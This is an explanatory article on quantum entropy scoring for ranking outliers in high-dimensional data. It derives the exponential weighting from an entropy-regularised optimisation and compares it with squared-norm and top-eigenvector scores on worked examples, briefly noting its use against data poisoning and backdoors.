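# Quantum entropy scoring for finding outliers in high-dimensional data

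## Why are outliers hard to find in high dimensions?

Quantum entropy scoring (QUE scoring) is a method for finding outliers in data whose points have many coordinates. It gives each point a score, and points with higher scores are more likely to be outliers. To compute the scores, the method weights each direction by the exponential of the data's variance along it. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) introduced it in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, partly to estimate an average from data that somebody has tampered with and partly to rank data points for inspection. Other researchers have since run it on the internal representations of neural networks to look for poisoned training examples, which are outliers planted by an attacker. The word "quantum" refers to an entropy formula from physics; the data are ordinary tables of numbers.

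In this literature, an outlier is a point generated by a different process from the one that produced most of the data, and an inlier is a point from the main process. Because the definition depends on a point's origin, an outlier may look ordinary. This hardly matters with two or three coordinates, because anyone can plot the points and see which ones lie far from the rest. With hundreds or thousands of coordinates, plots no longer help, and neither do most of the obvious numerical substitutes.

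### The setting and some vocabulary

The data are n points X_1, …, X_n in d dimensions. For example, the red values of the pixels in a 32 × 32 colour image form a point in 1,024 dimensions. A fraction ε of the points are outliers, and nobody has labelled them.

The theory assumes the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the outliers. The sample starts as n points drawn independently from some distribution. The adversary inspects all of them, removes εn points of its choice and puts arbitrary points in their place. Statisticians call the result an ε-corrupted sample. In Huber's older, milder model from the 1960s, the adversary adds outliers without having seen the sample and cannot delete anything. Deletion does some damage by itself. Removing the 5% of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) sample that lie furthest to one side moves the average of the rest by about 0.11 standard deviations. Real outliers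 can arise without an adversary, for example when somebody pools two studies whose populations differ, but a method that withstands ε-corruption also withstands these gentler cases.

The mean μ is the average of the points X_i. A direction is a vector v of length one, and the projection of X_i on it, v·(X_i − μ), is the point's signed distance from the mean along v. The variance along v is the average of the squared projections, and it equals vᵀΣv, where Σ is the d × d covariance matrix. The eigenvectors v_1, …, v_d of Σ are mutually perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue λ_j is the variance along v_j. No direction has more variance than the top eigenvector v_1, whose eigenvalue λ_1 is the spectral norm of Σ. Computing v_1 and λ_1 is therefore enough to check whether the variance is suspiciously large in any of the infinitely many directions.

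Whitening provides a baseline for judging what is "suspiciously large". It is a linear change of coordinates that gives the inliers variance one in every direction. The ideal version multiplies each point by the inverse square root of the inliers' covariance. Computing that exactly requires knowing which points are inliers, so Dong and colleagues estimate it from a separate clean sample of similar data and find that rough estimates suffice. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below assume whitened data.

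Testing a scoring rule requires data in which the outliers are already known. The usual measure of performance is the ROCAUC, the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen inlier. A value of 1 means that every outlier scores higher than every inlier, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

### Ordinary one by one, harmful together

If the inliers are Gaussian with variance one in every direction, an inlier's squared distance from the mean is a sum of d independent squares that average one each. This sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The distance itself is therefore close to √d, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7 however large d is. In 10,000 dimensions, practically all inliers are at a distance between 97 and 103 from the mean.

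Typical inliers lie about √d from the true mean, so a rule that discards points for being too far away can only remove those well beyond √d. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe how an adversary can exploit this by placing all the outliers at distance √d in the same direction. Each outlier is then as far out as a typical inlier, but together they shift the sample mean by ε√d, where ε is the fraction of outliers. With ε = 0.05, the shift is 0.5 in 100 dimensions and 5 in 10,000.

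Distances between points help no more than distances from the mean. Suppose the outliers scatter just as the inliers do but are shifted by 10 units along one direction, in 10,000 dimensions. Two inliers are typically 141.4 apart, and an inlier and an outlier are typically 141.8 apart. Both distances vary by about 1 from pair to pair, so a method that looks for points with unusually distant neighbours can barely distinguish the outliers from the inliers.

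Familiar robust averages also have trouble in high dimensions. The median of each coordinate has an error of order ε, which gives a total error of order ε√d across d coordinates. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others, can be off by as much, as Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) explain in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. The Tukey median avoids the dependence on d, but computing it is NP-hard in general. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), the same six authors measured errors on synthetic data with ε = 0.1, between 100 and 400 dimensions, and a thousand points per dimension. The errors of the plain mean, of pruning distant points and of the geometric median all grew with d, even though the sample size did too.

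Not every outlier needs to be found, because some do little harm. If an adversary scatters outliers at distance √d in random directions, they may be impossible to tell from inliers, but their effects on the sample mean largely cancel. To shift the mean substantially, many outliers must lie in a similar direction, which increases the variance along that direction and makes them easier to detect.

### A shifted mean leaves extra variance

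Suppose a group containing a fraction ε of the points has its centre at distance D from the inliers' centre, in direction v. The mean of the whole data set then lies εD from the inliers' centre. To shift the mean by δ, the group must be at distance D = δ/ε, so a smaller group must be farther away to shift the mean by the same amount.

Standing far off creates variance. Measured from the mean of all the points, the outliers' centre lies D − δ to one side and the inliers' centre lies δ to the other. The separation therefore adds

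ε(D − δ)² + (1 − ε)δ² = ε(1 − ε)D² = (1 − ε)δ²/ε

to the variance along v, which for small ε is about δ²/ε.

Suppose a fraction ε = 0.05 of the points are outliers that shift the mean by δ = 0.5 along a direction v. The outliers must then lie 0.5/0.05 = 10 units away. They add roughly 0.25/0.05 = 5 to the variance along v, or exactly 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 after centring. The inliers' own scatter contributes another 0.95, so the variance along v is at least 5.7, compared with about 1 in a clean data set. In 100 dimensions, a typical inlier also lies 10 units from the mean, so none of these outliers stands out by its distance, but their combined effect shows up in the top eigenvalue of the covariance matrix.

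The argument also works in reverse, which makes it useful for estimation. If the spectral norm is 1.1 and the inliers have variance one, outliers making up 5% of the data cannot have moved the mean by more than about 0.09 in any direction. An adversary who can also delete points can loosen this bound somewhat. Removing the most extreme 5% of inliers along v cuts their variance there to about 0.76 and allows a shift of about 0.14. Diakonikolas and Kane handle this by requiring the inliers to keep roughly the right mean and variance after the loss of any ε-fraction of them, and they show that large enough samples from well-behaved distributions meet this condition. Even with unlimited data, no estimator can guarantee an error below the order of ε for Gaussian inliers.

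### Two older scores

The facts above suggest two ways to score points, which fail on opposite kinds of outlier. The squared-norm score is ‖X_i − μ‖², the squared distance from the mean. The top-eigenvector score is (v_1·(X_i − μ))², the squared projection onto the direction of largest variance. Dong and colleagues call this second score naive spectral scoring.

In the example with 100 dimensions, the outliers shift the mean of all the points half a unit towards themselves, so each outlier lies 9.5 from the mean and its squared distance is about 90. Inliers average about 100, so roughly three in four score higher than the outliers, and the ROCAUC is near 0.25, worse than guessing. With the top-eigenvector score, the outliers still get about 90 but the inliers average about 1.25, which separates them almost perfectly.

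If the 5% instead scatter in all directions as inliers do, but one and a half times as far, an outlier's squared norm is about 225 against 100 for an inlier, and ranking by squared norm is nearly perfect. The variance rises only from 1 to about 1.06, equally in every direction. The top eigenvector therefore depends on sampling noise, and ranking by it gives a ROCAUC of about 0.63.

Between these extremes are data sets with several kinds of outliers. Dong and colleagues regard this as the case that matters, because a data set with several forms of corruption may contain as many different-looking groups of outliers. Suppose half of the 5% lie 10 units off along one direction and the other half lie 7 units off along a perpendicular one. The variances along these directions are about 3.4 and 2.1, both well above one. But the top eigenvector lies almost exactly along the first direction, and points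 in the second group project no further along it than inliers do. Scoring points by this projection therefore finds half of the outliers and ranks the rest among the inliers, for a ROCAUC of roughly 0.7. The squared norm also does badly, because neither group lies further out than an inlier.

Whitening matters most for the top-eigenvector score. If the inliers had variance 9 along some direction, that direction would be the top eigenvector, and the score would miss a group of outliers that adds 4.75 to the variance along a perpendicular direction.

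### Removing outliers one direction at a time

A natural response to the two-group example is to remove the outliers that the top eigenvector reveals and then look again. Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced this method, called the filter, in 2016 and turned it into a practical procedure a year later. Earlier work on learning linear separators under malicious noise had already removed outliers by projecting on the top eigenvector, but its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension. One round of the 2017 version works as follows.

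1. Compute the mean and covariance of the points that remain.
2. If the spectral norm is below a threshold, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise project every point on the top eigenvector and find a cutoff beyond which there are many more points than the inliers' distribution allows.
4. Remove the points beyond the cutoff and start again.

The filter removes some inliers, which is acceptable as long as each round removes more outliers than inliers. The variance argument makes this plausible, because in the 100-dimensional example the outliers are 5% of the points but hold about 79% of the total top-eigenvector score. In the 2017 experiments, the filter's error was almost identical to that of averaging only the uncorrupted points. Diakonikolas and colleagues added artificial noise points to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans and used the filter to recover a well-known picture in which the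 two main directions of variation resemble a map of Europe. The filter also removed some of the real people from the data, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Turkey had only four people in the data. A group that small is hard to distinguish from corruption with any statistical test, and whether it should be removed depends on the purpose of the analysis.

The threshold in the second step needs some care when data are scarce, because chance alone can then push the top eigenvalue of clean data well above one. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) revised the bound for that case, and eigenvalue pruning then came close to the mean of the inliers on Gaussian data. The general scheme is still in use. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) scores points by their squared projection on a top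 singular vector and shrinks the weights of the highest scorers. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) also builds on repeatedly removing high-scoring points.

The filter can need many rounds because each round deals with one direction, and an adversary can spread the outliers over many perpendicular directions. Outliers that stay at the inliers' distance of √d add about εd to the variance summed over all directions. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05 that is 500, enough to raise the variance by 5 in each of 100 directions. For a fixed ε, the number of directions grows in proportion to d, and it can reach d itself if the outliers may lie further out. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018) gives a worst case in which the number of top-eigenvector computations is proportional to d. Each computation takes time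 of order nd, up to logarithmic factors, so the whole run takes about nd². With a thousand dimensions, that can mean hundreds of rounds over the full data set.

Using several directions per round is not enough if the adversary can predict them. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) attributes the nd² running time of an earlier multi-directional filter to its deterministic choice of directions, which lets outliers go undetected in the space perpendicular to them. The 2023 algorithm picks the directions at random. In 2019, Dong, Hopkins and Li instead gave every direction some weight in every round, with the most weight on high-variance directions.

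## What is the quantum entropy score, and where does its formula come from?

A point's QUE score is a weighted average of its squared projections on the d eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, with weights that grow exponentially with the eigenvalues. Dong and colleagues define the score as

τ_i = (X_i − μ)ᵀ U (X_i − μ), with U = exp(αΣ) / tr exp(αΣ).

Here exp is the matrix exponential (explained below), tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), and α ≥ 0 is a number the user picks. The formula is the solution of a fairly simple optimisation problem.

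### Why a distribution over directions?

In whitened data with enough points to rule out chance, any covariance eigenvalue well above one must come from outliers, even if it is only the twentieth largest. Dong and colleagues therefore look for a distribution over directions that carries information about as many outlier directions as possible.

Suppose somebody draws a direction at random from d perpendicular directions u_1, …, u_d, with probabilities p_1, …, p_d. The variance along the drawn direction is, on average,

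p_1 u_1ᵀΣu_1 + … + p_d u_dᵀΣu_d.

This average is at most λ_1, which it reaches when all the probability is on the top eigenvector. Maximising it alone therefore gives the top-eigenvector score again, so a second term has to reward spreading the probability across directions. Dong and colleagues use the entropy of the probabilities, −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_d log p_d). It is zero when one direction has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log d, when all directions are equally likely.

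The entropy term leads to weights that change smoothly with the eigenvalue. A simpler fix would be to give equal weight to every eigenvector whose eigenvalue exceeds some cutoff, say 1.5, and none to the rest. An eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.49 would then get no weight, while one with eigenvalue 1.51 would get as much as one with eigenvalue 10.

It is convenient to store the distribution in a single matrix, U = p_1u_1u_1ᵀ + … + p_du_du_dᵀ, where uuᵀ is the d × d table of products of u's coordinates. This U is a density matrix, a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues (here the p_j) are non-negative and sum to one. The average variance is then the trace of the product UΣ, written ⟨U, Σ⟩. The entropy is S(U) = −tr(U log U), the von Neumann entropy, which equals the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues p_j. The problem that Dong and colleagues pose is

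maximise α⟨U, Σ⟩ + S(U) over all density matrices U.

The larger α is, the more the variance term matters relative to the entropy.

For example, in three dimensions with eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1 and α = 1, putting all the weight on v_1 gives an average variance of 3 and an entropy of 0, for a total of 3. Equal weights give an average variance of 2 and an entropy of log 3, for a total of about 3.10. The highest total is about 3.41, with weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

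### Solving the problem

The unknown is a whole matrix, but it reduces to a list of d numbers, because the best U has the same eigenvectors as Σ. To see this, take any density matrix U with eigenvectors u_i and eigenvalues p_i, and let

q_j = v_jᵀUv_j = p_1(u_1·v_j)² + … + p_d(u_d·v_j)².

The q_j are non-negative and sum to one, and ⟨U, Σ⟩ = λ_1q_1 + … + λ_dq_d. Replacing U with the density matrix that has eigenvectors v_j and eigenvalues q_j therefore leaves the variance term unchanged. It also cannot lower the entropy, because each q_j is an average of the p_i, and averaging of this kind never makes a distribution less even (by Jensen's inequality for the concave function −x log x). So it is enough to consider matrices with the same eigenvectors as Σ.

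What remains is to choose p_1, …, p_d, summing to one, so as to maximise

α(λ_1p_1 + … + λ_dp_d) − (p_1 log p_1 + … + p_d log p_d).

The standard tool for a maximum under a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier. Subtract ν(p_1 + … + p_d − 1), where ν is an unknown number, and set the derivative with respect to each p_j to zero:

αλ_j − log p_j − 1 − ν = 0, hence p_j = exp(αλ_j) · exp(−1 − ν).

The last factor is the same for every j, and the requirement that the p_j sum to one determines it. The result is

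p_j = exp(αλ_j) / (exp(αλ_1) + … + exp(αλ_d)).

Every p_j is positive, so the solution satisfies the condition that probabilities be non-negative. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. For any other weights q_j, the objective is lower than the maximum by the relative entropy q_1 log(q_1/p_1) + … + q_d log(q_d/p_d). In the small example, equal weights give a value 0.31 below the maximum.

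The last step turns the numbers back into a matrix. The exponential of a symmetric matrix has the same eigenvectors, with each eigenvalue replaced by its exponential, so exp(αΣ) has eigenvalues exp(αλ_j) and its trace is their sum. Dividing the matrix by its trace gives U = exp(αΣ)/tr exp(αΣ). Exponentiating the entries of Σ one at a time, an easy mistake to make in code, gives a different matrix, in which every zero in Σ becomes a one.

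Other measures of spread could replace entropy and would give different weights. For instance, subtracting half the sum of the squared p_j instead of adding the entropy gives weights that are zero below some cutoff and increase linearly with λ_j above it. The main argument for entropy comes from mean estimation over many rounds, where exponential weights have a proven bound. For outlier detection, the derivation shows which quantity the formula maximises, but experiments are needed to show whether maximising it finds outliers well.

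### Computing a score by hand

Because U has eigenvectors v_j and eigenvalues p_j, the score can be written without any matrix exponential:

τ_i = p_1(v_1·(X_i − μ))² + … + p_d(v_d·(X_i − μ))².

Anyone with a routine for eigenvectors can compute it as follows.

1. Subtract the mean from every point and compute the covariance matrix.
2. Find its eigenvalues λ_j and eigenvectors v_j.
3. Compute exp(αλ_j) for each j and divide by the total to get p_j.
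4. For each point, square its projection on each v_j, multiply by p_j and add up.

If a point in the three-dimensional example has projections 1, 3 and 0.5 on the three eigenvectors, its score with α = 1 is 0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 9 + 0.090 × 0.25, or about 2.89, most of which comes from the second eigenvector.

The ratio of two weights is p_j/p_k = exp(α(λ_j − λ_k)), so adding the same constant to every eigenvalue doesn't change the weights. When the variances are large, exp(αλ_j) can be too large for a computer to represent, and subtracting λ_1 from every eigenvalue first prevents this. Multiplying every eigenvalue by a constant does change the weights, which is why there are different versions of the formula below.

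### The two limits

At α = 0, every exp(αλ_j) equals one, every weight is 1/d and U is the identity matrix divided by d. The squared projections on d perpendicular directions add up to the squared length, so

τ_i = ‖X_i − μ‖²/d.

This is the squared-norm score divided by d, and it ranks the points identically.

The weight on v_j relative to the weight on v_1 is exp(−α(λ_1 − λ_j)), which goes to zero as α grows if λ_j is smaller than λ_1. If λ_1 is the unique largest eigenvalue, all the weight ends up on v_1, and τ_i approaches (v_1·(X_i − μ))², the top-eigenvector score. If several eigenvalues tie for the largest, the weight splits equally among their eigenvectors.

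The two older scores are the ends of a single family indexed by α. In the example, the point with projections 1, 3 and 0.5 scores 3.42 at α = 0 and 2.89 at α = 1, and its score approaches 1 as α grows. Dong and colleagues report that intermediate values of α did better than either extreme in both their theory and their experiments.

### The average score

A single score means little without a typical value to compare it with. The average over the data set is

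(1/n)(τ_1 + … + τ_n) = ⟨U, Σ⟩ = p_1λ_1 + … + p_dλ_d.

This follows because the average squared projection on v_j is the variance λ_j. The average score therefore rises from the mean of the eigenvalues at α = 0 toward λ_1 as α grows. In the example it is 2 at α = 0, 2.58 at α = 1 and 3 in the limit. The point that deviates mostly along the second eigenvector scores well above average at α = 0, slightly above at α = 1 and far below in the limit, where its score is 1 and the average is 3.

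Any density matrix U defines a scoring rule, and ⟨U, Σ⟩ is the average score under that rule. The QUE weights are the choice of U that maximises α times this average score plus the entropy of U.

On whitened data, the average score also gives a rough indication of whether outliers are present. The inliers' scores average about one whatever the weights, apart from a small correction for the shifted mean. If the average over the whole data set is 2.58, outliers must contribute roughly 60% of the total score, even if they are only a few per cent of the points. In each round, Dong and colleagues' mean-estimation algorithm compares an average of this kind with a threshold to decide whether to reduce the weight of any points.

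### What is quantum about it

The quantum entropy score is named after the von Neumann entropy from quantum mechanics, but the method doesn't need a quantum computer. A density matrix ρ describes a quantum system whose exact state is uncertain, and its von Neumann entropy S(ρ) measures that uncertainty. The exponential formula also comes from physics. If the matrix H represents a system's energy, the system's equilibrium state at temperature T, called the Gibbs state, is exp(−H/T)/tr exp(−H/T), in units where Boltzmann's constant is one. The Gibbs state is the density matrix ρ that minimises the free energy ⟨ρ, H⟩ − T·S(ρ).

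Replacing H with −Σ and the inverse temperature 1/T with α turns the Gibbs state into U. High-variance directions then correspond to low-energy states. Setting α = 0 corresponds to infinite temperature, where every state is equally likely. Increasing α corresponds to cooling towards absolute zero, where only the lowest-energy state remains.

Scoring a data set once requires little of this machinery. After the reduction to eigenvalues, the von Neumann entropy is the ordinary Shannon entropy of d probabilities, and the weights are a softmax of the variances. The matrix version matters more when the procedure runs for many rounds, because the exponent is then a running sum of covariance matrices. These matrices generally have different eigenvectors, so no single list of variances describes them all. Dong and colleagues treat entropy regularisation in this setting as equivalent to matrix multiplicative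 weights, an existing rule for choosing a density matrix in each round.

### Three scalings of the exponent

Published versions of the score put different multiples of the covariance in the exponential, so the same value of α can give quite different weights. The definition in Dong and colleagues' paper uses exp(αΣ), which depends on the units of measurement. Converting the data from metres to centimetres multiplies every variance by 10,000, and a moderate α then gives something close to the top-eigenvector score. Whitening removes this problem, but very strong outliers cause a similar one. With variances of 50 and 40 along two outlier directions and α = 1, the stronger direction gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of the other.

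For outlier detection, Dong and colleagues divide Σ by its spectral norm and use exp(αΣ/‖Σ‖). The largest exponent is then α, whatever the units or the strength of the outliers. Every direction gets at least e^(−α) times the weight of the top direction, or about 1/55 of it when α = 4.

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, use exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)), where I is the identity matrix (they write β for α). They use the scores to filter out suspicious clients when many clients train a shared model without handing over their data. The aim is to prevent backdoor attacks, in which planted training examples make a model misbehave whenever a chosen trigger appears in its input. Subtracting I has no effect by itself, because it lowers every eigenvalue by the same amount. The change comes from dividing by ‖Σ‖ − 1, the amount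 by which the largest variance exceeds the inliers' variance of one. A direction with variance one now has exponent 0, and the top direction has exponent α.

With eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1 and α = 4 in each formula, the weights are as follows.

| Matrix exponential | Equivalent α in exp(αΣ) | Weight on v_1 | Weight on v_2 | Weight on v_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(αΣ) | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
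| exp(αΣ/‖Σ‖) | 1.33 | 0.750 | 0.198 | 0.052 |
| exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)) | 2 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |

The versions that use the spectral norm differ more when the outliers are weak. If the top eigenvalue is only 1.2 and α = 4, exp(αΣ/‖Σ‖) gives the top direction about twice the weight of a direction with variance one. The formula of Wang and colleagues gives it 55 times the weight, which helps if the extra 0.2 comes from outliers. But in clean whitened data with 100 dimensions and 5,000 points, chance alone typically raises the top eigenvalue to about 1.3, and the formula would also give that noise direction 55 times the weight.

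Subtracting one also makes the formula fail in two cases where the other versions do not. If the top eigenvalue is below one, perhaps because the whitening used an overestimate of the inliers' covariance, the denominator is negative and the directions with the least variance get the most weight. If the data are whitened with their own sample covariance, Σ is exactly I and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Code that uses this version should check for both cases.

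### Centring and normalisation

Dong and colleagues' definition subtracts the mean from each point before scoring it. The detection algorithm, as they list it, subtracts the mean when computing the covariance but not when computing the scores from the whitened points. This looks like a slip, or an unstated assumption that the data already have mean zero, because their description of the code behind most of the experiments includes the subtraction.

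Following the listing literally, without centring the data, may give a different ranking. For example, if one-dimensional data have mean 5 and standard deviation 1, an uncentred point at 8 scores 64 and one at 2 scores 4, although both are three standard deviations from the mean. A point at the mean scores 25. Whitening does not fix this, because it multiplies the data by a matrix without shifting their mean to zero. The omission would matter for pixel values, for example, which are never negative.

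Before scoring, Wang and colleagues centre the data on an estimate of the inliers' mean that is designed to resist outliers. This is slightly better than centring on the mean of all the points. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, centring on the inliers' mean raises an outlier's squared distance from about 90 to 100.

Dividing by the trace is optional when only the ranking matters, because it divides every score by the same number. Dong and colleagues skip it in their fast implementation. The division is needed to compare scores between data sets or to check whether the average score is close to one.

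## Why does it catch outliers spread across several directions?

QUE scoring gives weight to every direction in which the data have unusually high variance, so a point can score highly by deviating along only one of them. How well this works depends on how strong the groups of outliers are, how many directions they occupy and how many data points there are.

### Two groups at right angles

Take whitened data in 100 dimensions, with 90% Gaussian inliers. Another 6% of the points are outliers that lie 5 units from the mean along the first axis, half of them on each side. The last 4% lie 5 units out along the second axis, again half on each side. On every axis except its own, an outlier varies just as an inlier does. The two sides balance, so the mean stays at zero and the outliers show up only in the variances:

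- first axis: 0.90 × 1 + 0.06 × 25 + 0.04 × 1 = 2.44
- second axis: 0.90 × 1 + 0.04 × 25 + 0.06 × 1 = 1.96
- each of the other 98 axes: 1

To compare scoring rules, measure how far a group's mean score lies above the inliers' mean score, in standard deviations of the inliers' scores. Call this the group's separation. An inlier's squared projection on any axis averages 1 and has variance 2, so its score has mean 1 and variance 2(p_1² + … + p_d²), where p_j is the weight on axis j. An outlier on axis j has a squared projection of 25 there instead of about 1, which raises its mean score by 24p_j. The separation is therefore

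24p_j / √(2(p_1² + … + p_d²)).

The squared-norm score gives each axis a weight of 0.01. The inliers' scores then have a standard deviation of √0.02, or 0.141, so both groups have a separation of 0.24/0.141, about 1.7. The top-eigenvector score puts all its weight on the first axis, so the 6% group has a separation of 24/√2, about 17, but the 4% group has none because its members look like inliers along that axis.

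QUE scoring uses exp(αΣ/‖Σ‖), here with α = 4. The exponents are 4 for the first axis, 4 × 1.96/2.44 = 3.21 for the second and 4/2.44 = 1.64 for each of the others. Their exponentials are 54.6, 24.9 and 5.15, and the total over all 100 axes is 584. Dividing by the total gives the weights in the table. The inliers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.19, so the separation is 24 × 0.0934/0.19 = 11.8 for the 6% group and 5.4 for the 4% group.

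| Score | Weight on first axis | Weight on second axis | Weight on each other axis | Separation of 6% group | Separation of 4% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Top eigenvector | 1 | 0 | 0 | 17.0 | 0 |
| QUE, α = 4 | 0.0934 | 0.0425 | 0.0088 | 11.8 | 5.4 |

QUE does well even though 86% of its weight is on the 98 axes that contain no outliers. Each of those axes has a small weight and their independent fluctuations largely cancel, so together they contribute only about 42% of the variance of the inliers' scores. Someone who knew the two outlier axes in advance could put half the weight on each and get a separation of 12 for both groups. QUE comes close to that for the 6% group and reaches a little under half of it for the 4% group.

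Groups of outliers are hard to catch with the top eigenvector when they lie in perpendicular directions. If two equally large groups instead lay 5 units out in directions 60 degrees apart, the top eigenvector would run midway between them, and both groups would project 4.3 units along it.

The groups lie on coordinate axes only to make the arithmetic easy. Rotating the data doesn't change the scores in the table, so any two perpendicular directions give the same result. A real outlier direction would usually mix many coordinates. If it didn't, checking each coordinate separately would reveal every outlier, because among 5,000 points we would expect fewer than one of the inliers' 450,000 coordinate values to fall beyond 5 by chance.

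### Separations are not error rates

A separation of 5.4 would mean almost no mistakes on a bell curve, but it allows more here because squared projections have a long right tail. In this example, about 0.35% of inliers score more than three standard deviations above the inlier mean with the squared norm, 1% with QUE and 2.2% with the top eigenvector, compared with 0.13% of values on a bell curve. The tail gets longer as a score concentrates its weight on fewer directions.

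Suppose the covariance is known exactly and we flag the 10% of points with the highest scores. With the squared norm, about half of the flagged points are outliers. With the top eigenvector, about 62% are, made up of the whole 6% group and a few members of the 4% group that score high by chance. With QUE, about 97% are. The ROCAUC is roughly 0.89 for the squared norm, 0.80 for the top eigenvector and above 0.999 for QUE. The squared norm therefore has a higher ROCAUC than the top eigenvector, even though fewer of the points it flags are outliers.

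### A strong group can hide a weaker one

In the table, the 4% group gets less than half the weight of the 6% group, although its members lie just as far out. The exponential magnifies differences in variance, which becomes a problem when one group adds much more variance than the others.

If the 6% group moves from 5 to 10 units out and nothing else changes, the variance along the first axis rises to 6.94. The exponent on the second axis falls to 4 × 1.96/6.94 = 1.13, compared with 0.58 on an ordinary axis, so the second axis has only 1.7 times the weight of an ordinary one, down from 4.8 times. The first axis now has 24% of all the weight and causes about 90% of the variance in the inliers' scores. The separation of the 4% group drops from 5.4 to 0.9, which is worse than with the squared norm.

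The 4% group itself has not changed, so the usual remedy is to remove the 6% group and score again. The 6% group is easy to remove here because it is now more than 60 standard deviations out. After that, the second axis has the largest variance, about 2.02, and the remaining outliers have a separation of 10.3. A single pass of QUE scoring can therefore miss outliers that a second pass would find easily. An adversary could exploit this by using some outliers as decoys, but here that would take 60% of the outliers and fool only someone who scores the data once. Accidental decoys, such as a batch of records in the wrong units, may be a more common problem.

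### Spreading the outliers over more directions

If the same 10% is split equally over k perpendicular axes, still 5 units out, the variance is 1 + 2.4/k along each outlier axis and 1 elsewhere. For now, we assume the covariance is known exactly.

The outlier axes all share the largest variance, so the top eigenvector could be any direction in the space they span. Scoring by that eigenvector gives a separation of 17/k, averaged over the groups. Scoring by squared norm gives 1.7 for any k. Weighting the k axes equally, if they were known, would give 17/√k.

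| k | Variance along each outlier axis | Top eigenvector (average) | QUE, α = 4 | Squared norm | Axes known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.40 | 17.0 | 14.6 | 1.7 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 1.7 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 1.48 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| 25 | 1.10 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

With a single outlier direction, the top eigenvector scores outliers slightly better than QUE, because QUE also gives weight to the other 99 axes. QUE is better with k = 2 or more outlier directions. By k = 10 the top eigenvector does no better than the squared norm, and by k = 25 QUE is only slightly better than the squared norm. These results are for α = 4, and the crossover points would change with α.

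Outliers can be even harder to find if they have no scatter along one another's axes. The variance along each outlier axis is then 0.9 + 2.5/k, which equals 1 when k = 25. At that point the covariance matrix is the identity, so all the weights are equal and QUE scoring is the same as squared-norm scoring. The squared norm fails too, because an outlier's squared length averages 100, the same as an inlier's, with 25 from its own axis and 75 from the 75 ordinary axes. No score that weights directions by their variance can find these outliers, even with unlimited data.

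The synthetic benchmark in which Dong and colleagues tested QUE scoring does not cover the case where a fixed set of outliers spreads across more directions without moving further away. They put the outliers at a distance proportional to √(k/ε), where k is the number of groups and ε is the outlier fraction, so each group adds about the same variance however many groups there are. That is a reasonable way to study many visible groups.

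### How many directions a sample can show

With a finite sample, the limit comes earlier, because chance spreads out the eigenvalues of clean whitened data. When d and n are both large, these eigenvalues lie between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))². With d = 100 and n = 5,000, the range is 0.74 to 1.30. An outlier direction stands out only if its eigenvalue falls outside this range.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2004), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found exactly how large the variance along a direction must be to produce a separate sample eigenvalue. They assumed that the true variance is one in all but a few directions and let d and n grow together. If the true variance along a special direction is above 1 + √(d/n), an eigenvalue separates from the rest. If it is below, the largest sample eigenvalue ends up where it would be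 in clean data. *Sparse PCA* (2024) calls this threshold the BBP transition, after the three authors' initials.

They proved this for complex-valued Gaussian data and conjectured the same threshold for real data. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (Baik and Silverstein, 2004) extended the result to real and non-Gaussian data and showed that a true variance λ above the threshold produces a sample eigenvalue near λ + (d/n)λ/(λ − 1). In a simulation with only 100 dimensions and 200 points, the formula predicted eigenvalues of 4.67 and 3.75, and the Gaussian sample had 4.66 and 3.55. *Central limit theorems for eigenvalues in a spiked population model* (Bai and Yao, 2008) allows the special coordinates to depend on one another, as they do in this example, where an outlier that deviates on one axis does not deviate on the others.

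For 5,000 points in 100 dimensions, the threshold is 1.141. This is lower than 1.30, the top of the clean range, because sampling inflates large eigenvalues. A direction with true variance 1.2 has a sample variance of about 1.32, just above the range.

The two groups in the first example are safe. Their variances of 2.44 and 1.96 show up as about 2.47 and 2.00. The direction must also be right, since the weights go to the sample eigenvectors. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the limiting squared overlap between the sample eigenvector and the true one, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for perpendicular directions:

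(1 − (d/n)/(λ − 1)²) / (1 + (d/n)/(λ − 1)).

This comes to 0.98 for the first axis and 0.96 for the second.

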